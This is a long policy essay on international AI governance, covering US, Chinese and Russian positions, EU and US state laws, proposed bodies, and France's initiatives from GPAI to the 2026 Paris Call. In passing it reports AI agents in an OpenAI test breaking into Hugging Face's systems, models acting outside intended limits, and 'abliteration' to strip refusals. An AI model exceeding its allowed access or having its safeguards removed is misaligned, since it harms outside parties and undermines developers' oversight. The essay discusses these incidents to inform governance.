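David Sacks, Trump's former "AI czar", said in June that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and that overregulation could make it lose that lead (Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). Even a modest rule like the 90-day wait that Amodei proposes would use up between a third and a half of the lead if it held up all progress and China did not wait too.

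The race with China is a good reason not to slow down alone, but not to reject an agreement that could slow China as well. Kratsios's conclusion follows only if China would refuse to join, or would join and cheat without getting caught. It is unclear whether China would refuse. It does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), and Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasts Xi with Trump, who wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". But a government that supports UN oversight could still refuse to let inspectors into its own country.

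The US administration makes arrangements with China when it sees a benefit. Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments had discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that could affect national security, as Borenstein and Peltz report in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be* (2026). They have since agreed on a hotline, which is useful to both but does not require either government to pass warnings on to the other 191 members of the UN.

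Trump also doubts that the danger is real. In the General Assembly speech he compared people who fear AI with people who, he said, had predicted that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. The 2018 UN report he was referring to did not predict that. Some warnings are exaggerated, and Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the University of Chicago's computer science department, told Borenstein that Guterres's talk of killer robots was no more useful than Trump's dismissal. Hoffmann thinks people should be debating which mechanisms would keep powerful autonomous systems under control. The break-in at Hugging Face has made it much harder to dismiss that question as ideological.

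### Russia's version

Russia also wants each state to set its own controls, but for different reasons. Its deputy ambassador told the Security Council that the most important way to reduce AI's risks was to keep humans in control of what it does. According to Shang and Tan, the deputy ambassador also said that international dialogue should be between governments. That would exclude companies and independent scientists.

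Russia is among the first members of WAICO, so it is willing to join an AI organisation, but it seems to object to one that could give it orders. The best argument for this view concerns military AI. Governments are responsible for their own armed forces, and few would let foreigners decide how their officers supervise a weapon. Many states that favour civilian AI rules would agree, which is partly why the UN's new AI bodies are not allowed to deal with military matters.

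But a weapon usually threatens people in another country. Kentaro Toyama, an information technology professor whom Borenstein and Peltz quote, says that in August 2026 a Russian drone that seemed to be using AI chose its own target and killed three Ukrainians. If Toyama is right, leaving human control of weapons to each state did not protect them.

### National laws that already bind

Lawyers who prefer national law can point to rules that companies must already obey. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. American companies want to sell to about 450 million Europeans, so the Act affects how they work in California too. California's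 own law makes large developers publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

An international agency would take years to reach this point, and might never get there. National laws also let governments learn from one another. If New York's reporting rule works badly, Illinois can write a better one, whereas 190 governments would have to renegotiate a mistake in a treaty.

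These laws leave gaps, though. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a product reaches the market, so lawyers can argue over whether it covers an accident like the one at Hugging Face. It also gives Europe little power over a company that keeps its best model for its own use. The American state laws are also vulnerable, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

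The laws also overlap. If a company's agents broke into someone else's network, the company would have to report it to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days. The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Each authority also defines a reportable incident differently. California uses the same threshold as Belfield, 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but the EU's is a tenth of that.

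Filling in three forms costs little for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but testing is more expensive. Belfield warns that developers might have to answer the same questions in a dozen slightly different ways, or even carry out several frontier training runs to satisfy different regulators. Regulators would also waste effort when they could instead specialise, with one national institute concentrating on biological risks, for example, and another on how models work internally.

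None of this requires a new organisation. Members of the international testing network could share the work, and companies would have good reason to welcome that. The network seems less able to stop governments from competing for AI companies by offering weaker rules, because regulators who agree on how to run a test can still disagree about whether to require it.

### One institution or many

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of trade, environmental and security agreements to assess whether AI needs one central body. They found arguments for and against it.

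A central body can be more powerful than several separate ones. The World Trade Organization can authorise a wronged member to retaliate with tariffs, and few of the world's many environmental bodies can do anything comparable. A central body can also be cheaper to take part in, which helps small countries that struggle to send competent delegates to a dozen separate meetings.

Large institutions are slow and can stop working. In 1947 about twenty countries agreed on tariff cuts in less than a year. The round of trade talks that began in 1986 involved more than 120 countries and took over seven years. Since the end of 2019 the World Trade Organization has had no working appeals body, because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. If only one institution governed AI, a single government might be able to disable it in the same way.

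Cihon and colleagues also argue that strict rules put countries off joining, while lenient ones achieve little. Founders who want every country to join may settle on a weak design that later members cannot fix. The researchers think this could be worse than having no central body.

With several institutions, governments can take an issue to whichever one suits them, a practice known as forum shopping. Rich countries did this when they moved intellectual property from a UN agency into trade talks, where they could offer or withhold access to their markets. But forum shopping can also help a good proposal that has stalled. When disarmament talks in Geneva failed to ban landmines, Canada invited willing countries to Ottawa, and 122 of them signed a ban in 1997, though the United States, Russia and China did not.

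Separate institutions can also work against each other. The ozone treaty encouraged manufacturers to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which don't deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate. Governments corrected the problem after a couple of decades, when they amended the treaty in 2016 to phase down these chemicals.

Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could help. But they expected AI governance to stay fragmented for the time being, and advised watching whether the separate institutions were organising themselves or were inadequate. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, opposed a new central body more firmly. They argued that rivalry between states and the failings of international institutions would hamper it too, so they preferred to strengthen existing institutions.

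Six years after Cihon and colleagues proposed their test, the result is mixed. The institutions have organised themselves fairly well on technical work. Testing institutes have agreed on shared methods, and the UN's scientists can draw on the existing safety report that Bengio chaired. The institutions have done much worse at dividing up responsibility. If AI agents started taking over computers in forty countries, each government would know whom to call at home, and Washington and Beijing could call each other, but nobody would be responsible for getting all forty to act together. Adding more overlapping institutions would not help, because each could assume that another was handling the problem.

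That is an argument for giving one body the job of convening states in an emergency, but it doesn't show that the same body should also set standards, inspect data centres and hand out computing power.

### A board for technology stability

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called the lack of global governance for AI an "enormous risk" in November 2026, citing dangers to the economy, biological security, democracy and human dignity (Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026)). Carney, who signed the Call for Control and is hardly an opponent of international institutions, has suggested an international body for "technology stability". The name suggests something quite unlike the IAEA and closer to the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. Ian Bremmer, a political risk consultant, and Mustafa Suleyman, an AI entrepreneur,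 proposed a "Geotechnology Stability Board" on the same model in 2023.

Leaders of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, created the Financial Stability Board in 2009, after the banking crisis. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from about 25 jurisdictions, including the United States and China. It has no founding treaty, and its decisions are not legally binding. Its members agree on standards by consensus, write them into their own rules and review one another's progress. Each year the board publishes a list of the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide, and national regulators make those banks hold more capital.

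Under the Financial Stability Board's standards, regulators from the main countries where a systemically important bank operates form a crisis group and plan together for its failure. When Credit Suisse collapsed in March 2023, Swiss officials ignored the plan they had prepared and arranged a sale to another bank over a weekend. But because of the crisis group, they and their foreign counterparts already knew one another and the bank. Regulators could set up a similar group for each leading AI developer without a treaty or a new headquarters.

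The obvious weakness is that members can fail to keep their promises. The United States, the EU and Britain all missed the January 2023 deadline for introducing the last part of the bank rules agreed after the financial crisis.

A second weakness, which matters more for AI, is that the model depends on members who already have regulatory powers. The officials on the board can give orders to banks, and had long experience of doing so before anyone asked them to coordinate. An AI board would include a European regulator with legal powers, testing institutes that cannot compel developers to cooperate, and an American task force without statutory authority. The members would have little to coordinate until more countries had passed laws, so people who like this model have a strong reason to support national regulation first.

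The board's chair, Andrew Bailey, also governor of the Bank of England, has told the G20 that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald (2026), in *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). Britain will lead the G20 in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants "a single set of global principles and standards" for AI, Borenstein reports. The G20 would be a natural place to create an AI board, since it has created a board once before and includes both leading AI powers. But it usually works by consensus, so the United States could block the proposal.

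### The allied partnership and its alternatives

Belfield considers a closer club, in which the United States and its allies would join with companies to train frontier models. The paper discusses this partnership alongside domestic regulation, an agency like the IAEA and a chip agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

| Institution | What it would do | Who would run it | How it would develop |
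|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | Assess risks before large training runs, check security, audit data centres, hold back unsafe models | National regulators | From notifying the government of a training run to needing its approval |
| International AI Agency | Set safeguards, monitor compliance, spread access | Member states | From joint testing by national institutes to trial inspections |
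| Secure Chips Agreement | Deny advanced chips to countries without certified regulation | States that join | From a register of chips to random audits and monitoring features on the chips |
| Allied partnership | Train frontier models in secure shared facilities | The United States, its allies and companies | From a pilot project to taking in the remaining projects, then agreements with adversaries |

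Belfield does not choose among the four proposals, because they are meant to support one another. Domestic rules would give the agency something to harmonise, and the chip agreement would give countries a reason to comply. In all four, access to advanced chips is a main reason to take part. The paper is hard to use as an argument for national law instead of an international organisation, because Belfield treats national law as the foundation of one.

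The case for the partnership starts with cost. Belfield calculates that by 2030 a frontier training run could use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4 did, and as much power as a city of a million people. Only the richest companies and states could pay for it. Belfield therefore thinks a joint project would be more legitimate, more secure and less open to misuse than one run by a technology giant or a single government. It would also give allies a say they now lack in how the most powerful models are built.

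Like Belfield's other proposals, the partnership makes less sense if frontier models stop needing so much computing power. It also depends on the United States being willing to share control, but the administration has so far offered its partners American products and help with growth. Companies that can raise the money themselves have little reason to give up their projects.

The claim that such a partnership would be "nonadversarial" is the hardest to accept. China would see its main rival pool money, researchers and chips with its allies to build the strongest AI in the world, while export controls denied China the best chips. At the Security Council in September, its ambassador, Fu Cong, was already warning against "a petty us-vs.-them clique in the tech sector" that forces countries to take sides, according to ABC News. The Financial Stability Board largely avoids this charge because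 China has been a member since it was founded. An allied partnership could not avoid it, because Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until the final stage, when the allies would already have built the AI that China fears.

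## What France attempted between 2018 and 2025

France has tried several of the designs that governments are now debating. It proposed a scientific panel in 2018. In 2024 a French government commission recommended a world organisation with binding standards, and in 2025 Paris hosted an AI summit about ten times the size of Britain's. In all three cases, the difficulty was how much an institution could do without losing US participation.

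### An IPCC for AI

The plan began modestly on 7 June 2018, when Macron and the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, called for an "international study group" to share research results and good practice (Government of Canada, *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence*, 2018).

Macron (2018) went further in November, in *IGF 2018 Speech by French President Emmanuel Macron*, promising to use France's G7 presidency the following year to create an equivalent of the IPCC. It would cover ethics as well as science, have the support of the OECD and UNESCO, and involve companies and civil society. Macron also gave a political reason for France to lead on digital technology. He saw a Californian internet run by unelected private firms and a Chinese one run by the state, and he wanted democratic governments to build a third kind.

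France and Canada called their body the International Panel on AI. Its proposed mandate, published by the Prime Minister of Canada in December 2018, already differed from the IPCC's. The panel would write reports when its members asked for them, but the mandate did not require regular assessments of the whole field. The panel would also help guide "the responsible adoption of AI", a more practical job than weighing evidence.

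By May 2019 Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain, India, New Zealand and the EU had expressed interest in the panel, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019). France and Canada planned to launch it that August at the G7 summit in Biarritz. A month after the summit, France's AI coordinator, Bertrand Pailhès, told parliament that the governments had agreed there to create the "IPCC of artificial intelligence" (Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès, coordonnateur national de la stratégie d’intelligence artificielle* (2019)). By then it was called the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). The United States was the only G7 member still refusing to join, WIRED's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* reported.

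### What it took to bring in the United States

The Trump administration argued that focusing too much on regulation would hold back American innovation. The Next Web's *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China’s influence* (2020) adds that officials feared damage to American technology firms, although the group could not regulate companies and its advice would not be binding. Cédric O, the French minister for digital affairs, warned Washington that staying out would help China.

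That argument, together with some changes to the group's scope, seems to have worked. When the United States joined in May 2020, Michael Kratsios, then the White House's chief technology officer, presented the partnership as a democratic answer to China's use of AI for surveillance. He described the American condition that the partnership "would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body" (Inquirer's *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China* (2020)). In 2026, Kratsios told the Security Council that AI needed no new global governance.

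There is little evidence that the United States stripped the plan of its substance. Even the 2018 mandate gave the panel no power to set standards, and France and Canada had organised it around topical working groups a year before the United States joined. They had moved away from the IPCC model mostly on their own. The American condition did, however, rule out the panel later becoming a regulator.

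### What the partnership produced

GPAI started work on 15 June 2020 with 14 countries and the EU as founding members. The *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) tied membership to human rights and "shared democratic values", which in practice kept China out. The OECD hosted the secretariat in Paris. A centre in Montréal supported the working groups on responsible AI and data governance, and one in Paris, run by the French computing institute Inria, supported those on the future of work and on innovation.

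The partnership's experts kept their jobs elsewhere, and the host governments funded the centres. Canada and Quebec promised the Montréal centre C$15 million over five years, or about C$3 million a year. That is enough for a small office that commissions studies, but a laboratory able to test frontier models would need far more.

GPAI's working groups produced useful but little-noticed reports on how organisations adopt AI, how it affects employment and how small firms could use it. For the *Innovation & Commercialization Working Group Report* (2025), 30 experts in 15 countries looked for ways to turn AI research into products. The report carries a disclaimer that its opinions are not necessarily those of GPAI or its member countries. Unlike IPCC summaries, these reports were not approved by governments.

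At a meeting in New Delhi in July 2024, GPAI's members merged it with the OECD's own work on AI. The combined partnership kept the GPAI name and had 44 members. The merger gave GPAI a permanent home and ended some duplication, since the OECD already had an AI observatory and a network of experts. But the body Macron had announced as the IPCC of AI became a programme of an older organisation. By then Bengio's safety report, a British initiative, had come closer to that model.

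### A world organisation on paper

France's advisers had already concluded that the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) was not enough. In 2023, the government appointed the French Artificial Intelligence Commission, chaired by the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, a former telecoms executive. Its report *Our AI*, published in March 2024, recommended a World AI Organization that would "define binding standards for AI systems" and for auditing them.

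The commission had counted at least fifty international initiatives on AI, most of them involving France. It thought they did not amount to governance, because their work was not binding and none had the resources or legitimacy to act worldwide. It wanted countries to set up the new organisation by treaty, starting at the summit that France was about to host.

The organisation would have set standards, assessed the state of knowledge as the IPCC does, and chosen priorities for projects of global interest, such as AI tools for the environment. A largely independent body inside it could have handled the technical standards so that both governments and companies would trust them.

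The proposed organisation was original in its membership. States and intergovernmental organisations would hold half of the seats, and individual representatives would hold the other half, divided into four groups for research, non-profit bodies, companies and local territories. The commission rejected a purely intergovernmental body because large private companies make so much of the progress in AI. It also rejected separate bodies for companies and states, as in air transport, where airlines have their own association and states have ICAO, because a few very large AI companies would dominate a companies-only body.

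States would pay half the budget and the non-state members the other half. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission did not explain where researchers and charities would find their share. Companies have the money, so the firms subject to the standards would probably pay much of the cost of writing them. The independent standards body would limit their influence, though the same members would help choose its governors.

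The commission tried to avoid this problem elsewhere by proposing a separate International Fund for Public Interest AI, so that the people setting standards would not also hand out grants. The fund would spend about €500 million a year on open AI services, independent research and innovation in fields such as health. Under a third proposal, "1% AI", anyone investing heavily in computing power would reserve 1% of that power for developing countries.

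In its budget table, the commission set aside €300 million over five years for the whole diplomatic initiative, in a plan costing €27 billion. The fund alone would have needed €2.5 billion over the same period, so other donors would have had to provide at least 88% of it.

The wording also left the choice of partners open. The summary refers to "a coalition of like-minded countries", while the full report presents France as a "point of equilibrium" between the United States and China. A coalition of like-minded countries would probably leave out China, and the United States had ruled out binding standards when it joined GPAI. The proposal therefore had no obvious way to bring in either country. The summit's final statement, eleven months later, mentions neither the organisation nor the 1% scheme.

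### Why France changed the subject of the summit

Britain's summit at Bletchley Park in 2023 and South Korea's in Seoul in 2024 focused on the dangers of frontier models. Bouverot organised the third summit, the AI Action Summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Its five themes were public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance.

*France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (Pouget, 2024) explained the French reasoning seven months before the summit. The commission's report had treated the gravest risks as largely hype, and suggested that they were being used to justify rules that would protect the leading American firms from competition. France preferred to promote openness, which also suited Mistral, its leading AI company. Pouget thought this could appeal to the many countries that worried more about missing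 AI's benefits than about losing control of it, but that France would have to show it was not just helping its national champions and offer a positive plan for dealing with the risks.

The Future of Life Institute (2024), an American non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, instead asked France to use the summit for safety talks among all the major governments, including China's. It hoped for a firm political commitment to new safety standards, and reminded the French of their long experience with international standards, going back to the metric system.

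On the eve of the summit, Macron announced €109 billion of private AI investment in France, to be spent over several years, much of it by foreign investors on data centres. The announcement succeeded as economic diplomacy, but it made Pouget's first condition harder to meet, because France was hosting a discussion about AI for everyone while using the occasion to promote itself as a place to build AI.

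### Who signed, and who did not

More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came to the Paris summit, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. Britain had limited its summit at Bletchley to about 100 people from 30 countries. The final Paris declaration, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), lists 57 countries as signatories, including China and India, along with international bodies and a few non-governmental groups. At Bletchley, 28 countries had signed.

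The signatories promised to make AI more accessible, avoid concentrated markets, study AI's effects on jobs and energy use, and improve international cooperation. They also reaffirmed their commitment to starting the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue, which the General Assembly created six months later. On safety, they praised the two earlier summits, "noted" the voluntary commitments made there, and said they would keep addressing risks to the integrity of information.

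The United States refused to sign. Its officials reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusion, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and warned Europeans that hasty rules could kill the industry. Britain refused for nearly the opposite reason. A government spokesperson said the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal well enough with the harder questions of national security. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, which had all signed at Bletchley, are also missing from the list of signatories.

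*The Times* reported during the summit that Washington had asked for a text with no reference to existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. The published statement does not mention existential risk but refers repeatedly to the other two. The omission may not have been a concession, since the French organisers had little interest in existential risk anyway. The United States still did not sign, and a text with more on security might have persuaded Britain to sign.

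### Current AI and INESIA

The summit produced two institutions. One is Current AI, a foundation that pays for open data, software and other tools that the market neglects. It grew out of a "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator" backed by France and eight other countries (Chile, Finland, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia). Governments, charitable foundations and companies, including Google, initially pledged $400 million, and its founders hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years.

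That target amounts to $500 million a year, close to what the commission had wanted for its international fund, so this proposal from the 2024 report changed little. It was also the easiest to carry out, because a foundation needs donors but not a treaty, and it has no authority over anyone.

The other institution was INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security, which the government announced on 31 January 2025, ten days before the Paris summit. At the Seoul summit, France had been among ten countries that, with the EU, promised to set up or support AI safety institutes and link them in a network. INESIA connects four existing organisations: Inria, the national cybersecurity agency, the national testing laboratory and a government unit that studies digital platforms. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry steer it together.

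INESIA was not a separate legal entity when it was founded. This let France quickly join the work of the other institutes, using people who already knew how to test software, but it left INESIA dependent on its members for staff and equipment. The commission had proposed spending €15 million over five years on France's public and private capacity to evaluate AI, while Britain had given its safety institute an initial £100 million.

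### Did Paris weaken the safety agenda?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended the summit, makes the most severe criticism in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* He says the organisers removed almost all discussion of risk. Sessions on security threats and companies' safety plans had to be held in hotels around the city, and the new International AI Safety Report was given a back room. Speakers at the opening dismissed existential risk as science fiction. Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity", and the Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the statement.

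An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2025) said that the earlier summits had obtained specific promises from AI companies to test their models, whereas Paris produced vague aims such as making AI "trustworthy". In *The Paris Summit*, Torchio (2025) found no substantial commitment to safety in the declaration, even though Bengio's report had just come out.

The organisers defended the summit by saying they had widened the conversation through what the statement called an "open, multi-stakeholder and inclusive approach". This defence has considerable merit. Most of the world's governments had not been invited to Bletchley, and a minister from a country with unreliable electricity may reasonably care more about access to computing power than about developers losing control of a model. The move away from "safety" also began before France's summit. South Korea had already dropped the word from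 its summit's title and added innovation and inclusion to the agenda, and Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit.

But wider participation does not explain the hotel rooms. A summit with five themes and 1,000 guests had room for a serious session on frontier models, and the countries attending for the first time were the ones least able to learn about the risks at home. Many of the companies that had promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks had done so by February 2025, CSIS notes, yet none presented its framework at the summit, so governments lost a convenient chance to ask about them in public.

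### Convening and building

France is unusually good at convening international talks. It belongs to the G7, the EU and the OECD, and has a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. Pouget adds that China and India have found France less judgmental than the United States or the EU, and that its president can act without much obstruction at home. In May 2024, France and China issued a joint declaration on governing AI, when few Western governments could have done so.

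France has also shown that a voluntary text can gather support quickly. When Macron promised an IPCC for AI in 2018, he was also promoting the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which more than 370 governments, companies and other groups joined within a day. The United States joined three years later, under a different president, but China and Russia never joined. Signing required little, and the text created no body to check whether signatories kept to it.

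France has had less success following up on the summits. The only institutions that survived were those that imposed no obligations, and even they needed outside support. GPAI moved into the OECD, and Current AI depends on donors. Some European officials, disappointed by the Paris summit, told CSIS they might call for an end to the summits so that governments could concentrate on GPAI and the UN's bodies.

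A different host might not have done better, because no diplomat could have persuaded the Trump administration to accept binding standards in 2025. But American opposition explains only part of the outcome. France decided how much to spend on its diplomatic initiative and where to hold the safety sessions. And in 2020, after two years of work, French and Canadian negotiators brought a reluctant White House into a new body by promising that it would never set standards. Negotiators could not make the same promise about a body that inspected AI developers.

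## What France proposed and obtained in 2026

France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and the UN Security Council presidency that September, and it raised AI in both. In June Macron asked the United States to share its best models with other democracies, and in September he called for an international AI organisation. The declaration he obtained in November provides for neither.

### Evian and the American models

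The week before the G7 leaders met at Evian-les-Bains, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline on 12 June to comply, although it thought the security concern did not justify the order (Newsday, 2026). European governments already worried about depending on American AI, and now they had seen the US government cut off foreign users at short notice.

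Macron responded on 17 June, after a working lunch with the G7 leaders and more than a dozen heads of AI companies. He said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called their reaction "strictly nationalist". He said he had made a forceful plea for the United States not to keep the most advanced AI to itself. He wanted the democracies' security and cybersecurity agencies to start working together so that their governments could deal with one another smoothly. He also warned that American AI firms could lose value if they cut off access at will, and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed.

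Macron accepted restrictions on access to advanced AI systems but would have exempted America's allies. He said democracies ultimately wanted to keep such systems away from authoritarian regimes. The resulting club would leave out China. Washington also had little reason to agree, since the allies were already paying customers and had no frontier models of comparable strength to offer in exchange.

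At the same lunch, Sam Altman asked for an "international forum" that would set testing standards accepted worldwide, provide impartial analysis of what models can do and how dangerous they are, and give governments a place to cooperate. In 2023, he and two colleagues had proposed a much stronger body, which could inspect AI systems and restrict their release. The UN already had a scientific panel and was about to hold its first Global Dialogue, so the forum's main addition would have been common testing standards.

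Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, said that participants had discussed several proposals for governing AI jointly. "I think the consensus was we need something," Gomez told the Associated Press. Anthropic's two models became available again on 1 July, according to Lawfare, but France had gained no say over whether Washington would withdraw them a second time.

### The Security Council meeting

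At Evian, France had complained about losing access to a product. It gained a stronger argument in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, describes as Franco-American.

In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle*, Barrot gives his reasons for going to the Security Council. The accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic were serious and happened after both companies had promised to secure their models better. They showed that models can act outside the limits their designers intended, which Barrot considers a real threat to international security. France, a permanent member, also held the presidency at the time, so it could put the subject before the Council while leaders were in New York for the General Assembly.

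Barrot says he decided to "summon" Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, though the Council has no power to make a company's chief executive appear. Altman came in person on 23 September, and the other two spoke by video. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had briefed the Council in 2023, but this time its members could hear from the heads of two companies whose models had just broken into other people's systems, and from one of the victims.

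The speakers' requests overlapped a good deal, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Yoshua Bengio warned of catastrophic misuse, loss of control and the concentration of power. He wanted governments to agree on what counts as an AI incident and set up a shared way to report them. He also wanted international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design, which would reduce the need to catch dangerous behaviour afterwards.

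Altman said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. He asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast incident reporting, and secure channels for governments, technical experts and critical infrastructure operators to warn one another about new vulnerabilities.

Amodei sorted his proposals by how hard it would be for countries to agree on them. He suggested that all countries might support a narrow ban, such as one on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted systems for states to assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments, common safety tests, and a way to notify governments of incidents that matter for global security. He was the only one of the four whom Xinhua reported as asking for verification between states.

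Delangue worried less about powerful AI itself than about who has it, and warned of an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He wanted more open-source tools, and suggested that companies should have to share the full record of what their agents did so that others could learn to defend themselves. Such a requirement would have helped after the July attack, because only OpenAI could see all of its agents' reasoning. But criminals could also learn the method from a complete record of a successful attack, so someone would need to decide who may read it and when.

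Barrot asked for an international framework. He has since called the meeting the first step in a regulatory effort that will take time but is "irreversible". Xinhua reported speeches but no decision, so this is more a hope than a result. France could not have obtained a binding decision, because the United States could have vetoed it. France did get the attention of the major powers and the companies at the same time. Guterres raised AI in the Council again in November, after the French presidency had ended.

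### France joins the Call for Control

France had not signed the Call for Control at its launch, two days before the Council met, although Germany, Spain and the Netherlands had. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* called the French absence particularly visible. It added that Britain, Japan, India and South Korea had not signed either, and that a government can decline to sign a text without opposing it. Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister for AI and digital affairs, had not commented by 23 September.

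France joined that same day, as Perspektif reported. Neither publication gives the government's reasons for waiting or changing its mind. A dislike of mandatory testing, which could burden the French developer Mistral, would explain the delay but not a signature two days later. It seems more likely that France was busy with its own meeting and did not want to arrive there as one of twenty signatories to a Nordic text. Finland and Norway ended the week with the larger coalition behind a possible new institution, and France joined that coalition late.

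### What Macron said before the Pope

On 25 September, Pope Leo XIV spoke to about 500 guests at the Élysée during the first official papal visit to France in nearly two decades, ABC News' *Pope Leo meets with France's Macron in Paris* (2026) reported. Macron used the occasion to call for an "international organisation" for AI.

He gave two reasons, according to an Agence France-Presse (AFP) report published by Noovo Info. He said that the most capable models must not end up in the hands of a few who would decide for all of humanity, and that rapid progress must not lead people to lose control of AI, which should be "a servant and not a master".

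In the passages that AFP reported, Macron did not say what the organisation would do, who would join it or where it would be based. His two reasons for proposing it would justify different functions. Governments that fear concentration would want to spread access to powerful models, or to own some jointly. Governments that fear a loss of control would want inspections and limits, and perhaps fewer people with access. A single laboratory under international control might serve both purposes, but Macron did not propose one.

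It is also undecided which countries would be members. At Evian he had spoken of democracies keeping advanced AI from authoritarian regimes. But an organisation meant to stop a few people from deciding for all humanity would presumably have to admit China and many other countries that are not democracies.

Jean-Luc Mélenchon, the presidential candidate of the left-wing party La France insoumise, welcomed the speech as a call for a "world authority" of the kind that the Pope, China and more than 20 countries were proposing. This was useful support from a political opponent, but Mélenchon was praising a bolder plan than Macron had described, since an organisation, unlike an authority, need not have the power to give orders. The 20-odd countries had only agreed to explore creating an institution, and China's organisation has no power to inspect anyone.

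The French Artificial Intelligence Commission had been far more precise in 2024, when it proposed a membership, a way of dividing the budget and a separate body for technical standards. A president may have good reason to leave these details out of a speech, since any country that dislikes the proposed seat or voting rules can reject the plan before talks begin. But the details must be settled eventually, and Macron's next opportunity to provide them came six weeks later.

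### The three commitments of the Paris Call

About 50 people, including Altman, Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined Macron's meeting on 9 November, some at the Élysée and others by video. The meeting produced the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Élysée. The Dutch government also published it on Government.nl as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

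**Evaluation.** Policymakers, researchers and developers commit to creating a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They would build on existing frameworks and agree on technical standards, tools and methods. They would focus on misuse, especially for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and on the risks of models that act more independently or pursue the wrong goals. They recognise that the existing network of national testing institutes can help make methods and results comparable across countries.

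The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, and to create a public repository that could hold testing protocols, benchmarks and stress test results. This would help countries that cannot test a frontier model themselves. But no signatory is responsible for running the repository. The declaration also has no rule for deciding which findings are sensitive, so a company could publish only its reassuring results.

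On responsibility, the signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognised, with oversight by those authorities and evaluation by independent third parties. This is the firmest language in the declaration, but its force depends on each country's standards. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in the United States, where California has a law on frontier models but Congress has not passed one.

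Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will also support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in keeping with "existing practices and arrangements". This wording gives no new access to evaluators whom a company has always turned away.

The promise to install shutdown mechanisms is more specific and covers models during training and internal use as well as after release. The coverage before release matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in one of OpenAI's own tests. The promise applies only to operations the developer controls, so it does not cover copies of a model that other people have downloaded. For those copies, developers only acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a way of editing a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests, and want to address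 it without losing the benefits of open release.

Other parts of this commitment are even weaker. Developers recognise that their internal rules should require continuous monitoring, rigorous testing and protection for researchers who report problems. Policymakers recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. Neither group promises a particular rule, and accident victims could not sue anyone on the basis of this text.

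**Warnings.** All three groups commit to sharing information, reporting incidents and developing early warning systems. But they only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing reporting arrangements so that companies and governments classify incidents in the same way and promptly share news of serious ones. The declaration sets no deadline for reports and does not say who should receive them. Policymakers do commit to offering whistleblowers confidential channels for raising concerns without fear of retaliation.

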